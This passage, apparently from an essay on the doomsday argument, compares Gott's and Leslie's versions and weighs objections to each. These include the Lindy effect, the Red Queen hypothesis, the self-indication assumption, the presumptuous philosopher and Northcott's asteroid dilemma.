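The rule can score well overall and still make bad individual forecasts. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule gave him an even chance of being out of office within the next 127, but he stayed for another 2,795. Queen Elizabeth II had reigned for 41 years, and the rule gave her an even chance of reigning for 41 more, which would have taken her past the age of 108. Both forecasts count as successes at the 95 per cent level, as does a later one for the musical *Cats*. Caves calculated that at the end of November 1999 the rule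 gave the show a 20 per cent chance of running for at least another 68 years, but it closed 285 days later.

A proper test of the forecasts would sort the cases by age and check whether half of the old ones, and half of the young ones, lasted at least as long again as they already had. Gott does cite one relevant study, in which Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle looked at 2,256 leaders and found that, of the variables they examined, time already spent in power best predicted how much longer a leader would last. This supports using age to forecast the future of leaders, though not of species.

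### When age is evidence of a long future

Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, called Gott's argument self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought it mostly right in the absence of other information. He and Kierland defend a fairly modest claim. They think that in many circumstances an older thing should be expected to last longer, even if Gott's exact numbers are wrong. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks, though nobody should give the long-married couple a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting 39 times as long again. Older adults, however, should be expected to have less time left than younger ones. The direction and strength of the relation between age and remaining time depend on the prior. Monton and Kierland accept that total ignorance of scale is rare in practice, and they leave the forecast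 for humanity out of their defence because it raises further problems.

The tendency of older things to last longer is also called the Lindy effect. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that it can arise even if the thing never gets sturdier. Suppose that something has a constant but unknown chance of ending in each unit of time, and you treat every value from zero up to some maximum as equally likely. The longer the thing survives, the more evidence you have that the chance is low. In the long run, the probability of surviving to a time T falls in proportion to 1/T, so the thing has an even chance of lasting as long again.

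A survival probability proportional to 1/T corresponds to a prior for the duration proportional to 1/T², which is the prior Caves says Gott needs. Gott's rule therefore follows, at least for long durations, if you know that the risk is constant but know nothing about its size. This also explains why the atom's age is informative only if you don't know its decay rate, since the age is evidence about that rate.

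Ord's result requires that the risk could be arbitrarily close to zero. If you are sure that the risk is above some minimum, the effect eventually fades. So anyone who thinks a species confined to one planet always runs some risk from asteroids and volcanoes should give less weight than Gott does to very long futures.

The assumption of a constant risk is a bigger problem for humanity. Surviving for 200,000 years is good evidence that asteroids, volcanoes and ordinary diseases are unlikely to cause our extinction in any given century. It is hardly any evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years. If you counted from 1945 and treated the risk since then as constant and unknown, the same reasoning would give us only an even chance of surviving another 80 years or so. That figure deserves no more trust than Gott's, since it comes from a prior on which a 30 per cent risk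 of extinction every year is as plausible as a 0.3 per cent risk. But to choose between the two starting dates, you have to decide which dangers matter most, which takes the kind of evidence that Leslie starts from.

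## Whether Leslie's version is better supported

Leslie's version is clearly better than Gott's in one respect, because it starts from evidence about actual dangers. His second premise, that your birth rank is more probable if humanity ends early, is less secure. It holds only if you may treat yourself as a random human, and evidence about dangers cannot support that assumption. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says he has met over a hundred objections to the argument, many of which contradict each other. The objections that matter most for the comparison with Gott are about whether you may treat yourself as a random human.

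### Random years and random births

Gott treats your position as a random draw from the years of human history, while Leslie treats it as a random draw from all human births. Sober points out that these assumptions are incompatible unless births occur at a constant rate throughout that history.

If a species lasts ten centuries, with a billion births in the first nine combined and nine billion in the last, a random year has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the last century, but a random birth has a 90 per cent chance. Leslie's choice to sample births is easier to defend, since people do the observing. Sober doesn't count the conflict between the two sampling assumptions against Leslie, because Sober thinks Gott's is false.

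### Do older species last longer?

One testable consequence Sober draws from Gott's assumption is that an older species should probably outlast a younger one. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that, within various taxonomic groups, a genus or family is about equally likely to die out whatever its age. Van Valen called his explanation the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Sober illustrates it with a species of bear that needs longer fur as the climate cools. The bear's risk of extinction may fall over time if its fur lengthens faster than the cold increases, and rises if its fur lags behind. Van Valen thought most species just about keep up.

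Sober concludes that nobody can settle the relation between age and remaining time in advance, and he expects that most biologists would tell anyone without data to "go out and get some".

He concedes that Van Valen studied genera and families, not species, and made his comparisons within groups. That restriction matters because, as Ord showed, age is still informative when the risk is constant but its size is unknown. If extinction rates differ between groups and you don't know which rate applies to a species, its age is some evidence about its future. For mammals, though, we have a rough idea of the rate. A constant risk at that rate gives the same range that Gott took from the mammal record, whatever the species' present age, so in that calculation Gott was in effect agreeing with Van Valen.

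The physicist Ken Olum examined why Gott's forecasts for Broadway did so well. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The number of shows in each doubling of the running time peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell, whereas the vague prior implies that it would stay constant. Beyond the peak, the distribution of running times T was roughly proportional to 1/T^1.7, which is close to 1/T², the prior that Caves says Gott needs. Gott had used the wrong prior and left out the greater chance of finding a long-running show on stage, but these two errors nearly cancelled for shows past the peak.

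Gott's rule overstates the chance that a new show will close soon. It gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156, but in Olum's data the figure was only 78 per cent. Gott was lucky that few of the plays in his sample were that young, and Olum sees no reason to expect similar luck with the human race. He thinks a sensible forecast for us has two peaks, because we may well destroy ourselves fairly soon, but if we don't, we may colonise the galaxy and last a very long time. A prior that falls smoothly, as 1/T² does, cannot represent this.

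### Urns, drivers and arrows

In his book, Leslie considers the objection that no deity drew our souls from an urn and put them into bodies. He replies that urns are useful in many calculations about things that have nothing to do with urns. Suppose Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, and Jim has had twenty accidents while Mike has had none. If they were equally good drivers, this would be like drawing twenty times from an urn with one ball marked "Jim" and one marked "Mike", putting the ball back each time, and getting "Jim" every time. The chance of that is about one in a million. Or suppose an arrow hits you on a small island. If this was bad luck, it was like drawing your square foot of ground from an urn with a slip for every square foot. That is unlikely, so you have reason to suspect that somebody aimed at you.

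Sober doesn't object to either example, but he thinks urns are appropriate only where there is a chance process for them to represent. Jim has some tendency to crash, and the archer either shoots at random or aims, but nothing has a tendency to give you one date of birth rather than another.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, deny that the self-sampling assumption needs such a process, a "stochastic time-traveling stork". They take the assumption to be a rule about how confident you should be, which seems right as far as it goes. No chance process produced the trillionth digit of pi, but if you haven't looked it up, it is sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth.

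However, if no process fixes the probabilities, we need some other reason for choosing them, and Sober rejects the principle of indifference. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues more generally that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign probabilities that are purely about your own location in the world. If Adlam is right, you could decline to treat yourself as a random human without making a mistake. Bostrom's sealed room makes the self-sampling assumption attractive but doesn't show that you have to accept it.

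### The clubs that Sober joined

Sober also argues that Leslie's assumption is false. If you have a random place in human history, your expected place is in the middle, which comes earlier if the human race ends early. The ideal test would be for Sober to join many equally old species at different times and see whether the ones he joined first died out first. Since he can't do this, he uses organisations instead. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, an orchestra as a teenager, and later a sailing club and then the American Philosophical Association. Sober argues that if these are all equally old and still exist, Leslie's assumption implies that the ones he joined earlier should tend to fold earlier. He sees no reason to expect this unless joining an organisation somehow affects how long it lasts.

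This test is unfair because requiring all the organisations to exist today removes the correlation Sober is looking for. Suppose clubs last either 100 years or 1,000, and you belong to two clubs that are both 80 years old. You joined one in its 20th year and the other in its 60th. If you joined at random times, the probability of joining in any particular year is 1/100 for a short-lived club and 1/1,000 for a long-lived one. Joining in year 20 and joining in year 60 therefore both favour a short life by 10 to 1. So Leslie's assumption predicts no difference between the two clubs, which is what Sober expects to find.

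A more important difference between clubs and the human race is that you would have existed whether or not you joined the sailing club. If a club that lasts ten times as long has ten times as many members, it also had ten times the chance of having you as one of them. Your membership then favours the longer-lived club by 10 to 1, which cancels the effect of your joining date. The best-known objection to Leslie is that the same cancellation occurs for the human race.

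### Whether your existence is evidence

The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised this objection in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, showed that the cancellation is exact. It depends on the self-indication assumption, the rule that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Take Bostrom's totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans again, with a prior of 5 per cent for the smaller. The odds in favour of the smaller total change as follows:

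| Evidence taken into account | Multiply the odds by | Odds for 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The known dangers | – | 1 to 19 |
| You exist | 1/1,000 | 1 to 19,000 |
| Your birth rank is 60 billion | 1,000 | 1 to 19 |

The probability of the smaller total is back to 5 per cent, so the dangers are only as serious as they looked at the start.

Kopf and colleagues compare this to houses on two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is probably on the long road. But if you then learn that it is the third house from the north end, the two roads become equally probable, since each has one such house. To get Leslie's result, you would have to toss a coin to choose the road and then pick a house on it at random. Being third from the north end would then favour the short road by 100 to 1.

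They do not claim to have refuted the doomsday argument. In their view, it depends on what the prior is about. You need to revise the prior if it is the probability that a history containing you has a certain length, but not if it is simply the probability that human history has that length. Leslie's 5 per cent looks more like the second kind, because it comes from things like nuclear weapons and escaping methane, which affect how long the human race will last regardless of who is asking. Leslie would reply that there is no difference, since you exist in either case.

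Olum explores the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning makes heads 99 per cent probable. Olum thinks the probability is one half, because there would be ten people in your position either way.

He then describes two laboratory versions on which he thinks everyone would agree. In the first, the experimenter picks 10 or 1,000 people at random from a large pool. You are much more likely to be picked if the coin lands tails, and this offsets the evidence from your low room number, leaving heads and tails equally probable. In the second, the experimenter guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands. Being picked is then no evidence about the coin, and your low number makes heads 99 per cent probable.

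Olum argues that being born is more like the case without a guaranteed place, because the experimenter could guarantee places to at most ten people. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 others have no guarantee and can't reason as you do. To get Leslie's answer, you have to assume that you were bound to exist no matter how many people there would be.

Leslie had already considered the objection, and Kopf and colleagues quote his reply. In an ordinary lottery, people exist whether or not they get a ticket, so having one may suggest that many were sold. But he thinks it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". This is a good reply to anyone who believes in such souls, but it is hard to reconcile with his defence of urn analogies. If Leslie can reason as if his name had been drawn from an urn, Olum can reason as if he had been picked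 from a pool of possible people, even though neither selection took place.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Leslie has a stronger reply, based on L. S. Marochnik's theory that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. If astronomers discovered that the Sun was at that distance, this would surely support the theory. But the self-indication assumption already favours the rival theory that planets are everywhere, because that theory allows for more observers. The discovery only cancels this advantage, returning the two theories to their original probabilities. Olum accepts this, though he admits it is quite counterintuitive.

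Bostrom's example is more extreme. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is a trillion times more probable. Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally probable beforehand, but suggests that very large universes might warrant low priors. Similarly, if a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow in return for one today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he offers ten million. Your trust in his promise must therefore fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises.

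Bostrom and Ćirković reply with two theories in which the universe is the same size but differs in how densely it is populated, so a low prior for large universes makes no difference. The philosopher bets on the more crowded universe and loses. But he was so confident beforehand that he thinks the experiment is far more likely to have gone wrong than his theory is to be false, so he bets again.

They do not endorse Leslie's conclusion either. In Bostrom's later theory, the group of observers you compare yourself with can depend on your information at the time, and you can reject the group that the doomsday argument needs.

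Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, defends the assumption by arguing that anyone who rejects it has to make absurd predictions about future chance events. Suppose a random number generator will pick a number from 1 to 50, and a nuclear device will destroy the world if the number is 47. Otherwise humanity will probably have a long future. The chance of 47 is 2 per cent. But if the totals are again 200 billion and 200 trillion, Leslie's method multiplies the odds of 47 by 1,000, so by his method you should be about 95 per cent sure that the number will be 47.

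Adelstein thinks it is obvious that your confidence in a future event should not depend in this way on its consequences. The presumptuous philosopher is different, because his conclusion is about something already settled. If an improbable past event would explain what we see now, we often accept that it happened.

Adelstein also argues that the self-sampling assumption faces its own version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that there were quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us. The philosopher tells them that they must be mistaken, because if they were right, a random human would almost certainly have been prehistoric. This case is awkward for Leslie, but the self-indication assumption also has consequences that are hard to accept. Adelstein agrees that it supports the existence of infinitely many people, and even of every possible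 person.

### An asteroid with an even chance of hitting

Leslie could reply to the random number generator by appealing to indeterminism, since he allows that the shift is weaker when the future is still open. He could not give that reply to an example in Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* (2016). Astronomers find a large asteroid that will reach the Earth in a few days, and calculate a probability of 0.5 that it will hit us and kill everyone. No expert disputes the figure. The uncertainty comes entirely from imprecise measurements of the asteroid's path.

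If your birth rank should change this probability, the doomsday argument contradicts well-established astronomy, and if it shouldn't, the argument is irrelevant because the astronomers' figure is all you need. Northcott holds that the observations "trump" the doomsday argument. If a few more hours of observation raised the probability to 0.75, we would all accept the new figure without correcting it for birth rank. He also imagines a second asteroid heading for Mars, with the same evidence and the same probability of a collision. A collision with Mars would hardly affect the number of humans, so anyone who applied the doomsday argument would have to give different probabilities to two physically identical situations.

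Northcott wrongly assumes that Leslie's argument would lower the probability of a collision with the Earth, on the grounds that it leads us to expect humanity to last much longer than a few days. The argument would raise that probability, because Leslie's likelihoods always favour the earlier end. Suppose there will be 60 billion humans in total if the asteroid hits and 200 billion if it misses. Your birth rank is then 3.3 times as probable if it hits, and the probability of a collision rises from 50 to 77 per cent. If the larger total is 200 trillion, it rises to more than 99.9 per cent, so the dilemma is just as serious as it would be if the probability fell.

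Leslie's main advantage over Gott was his respect for empirical evidence, and this example is a good test of it. We have excellent evidence about the danger, but his method still overrides it, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how well we know the prior. It is hard to believe that the astronomers could improve their forecast by counting how many people have been born, though Leslie could reply that our birth rank is relevant evidence they have left out.

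Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a principled reason to side with the astronomers. The philosopher David Lewis held that you should usually match your confidence in an event to its known chance. Thomas argues that this applies once you know who and when you are. So if early doom has a known chance of one half, you should still give it one half after learning that you are the 70 billionth person. It follows that someone with no idea of their place in history should be extremely confident of a long future. Thomas doesn't find this very worrying, since hardly anyone is in that position. The self-indication assumption gives the same result, but Thomas doesn't need to treat your existence as evidence.

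Leslie's 5 per cent, however, is a guess rather than a known chance. Northcott thinks this makes no difference. If you estimate a coin's bias from 10 tosses instead of 100, your estimate is less certain, but that is no reason to move it up or down. The one alternative he allows is to let the doomsday argument set the prior before we consider any empirical evidence. Leslie considers the evidence first and then applies the argument. Northcott acknowledges that the order doesn't affect the arithmetic, but he suspects that we now have enough evidence about humanity's prospects to swamp any such prior. For that to happen, the evidence would have to push the risk close to zero or to certainty. Leslie's own reading of the evidence leaves the risk at 5 per cent, where multiplying the odds by 12.7 still makes a large difference.
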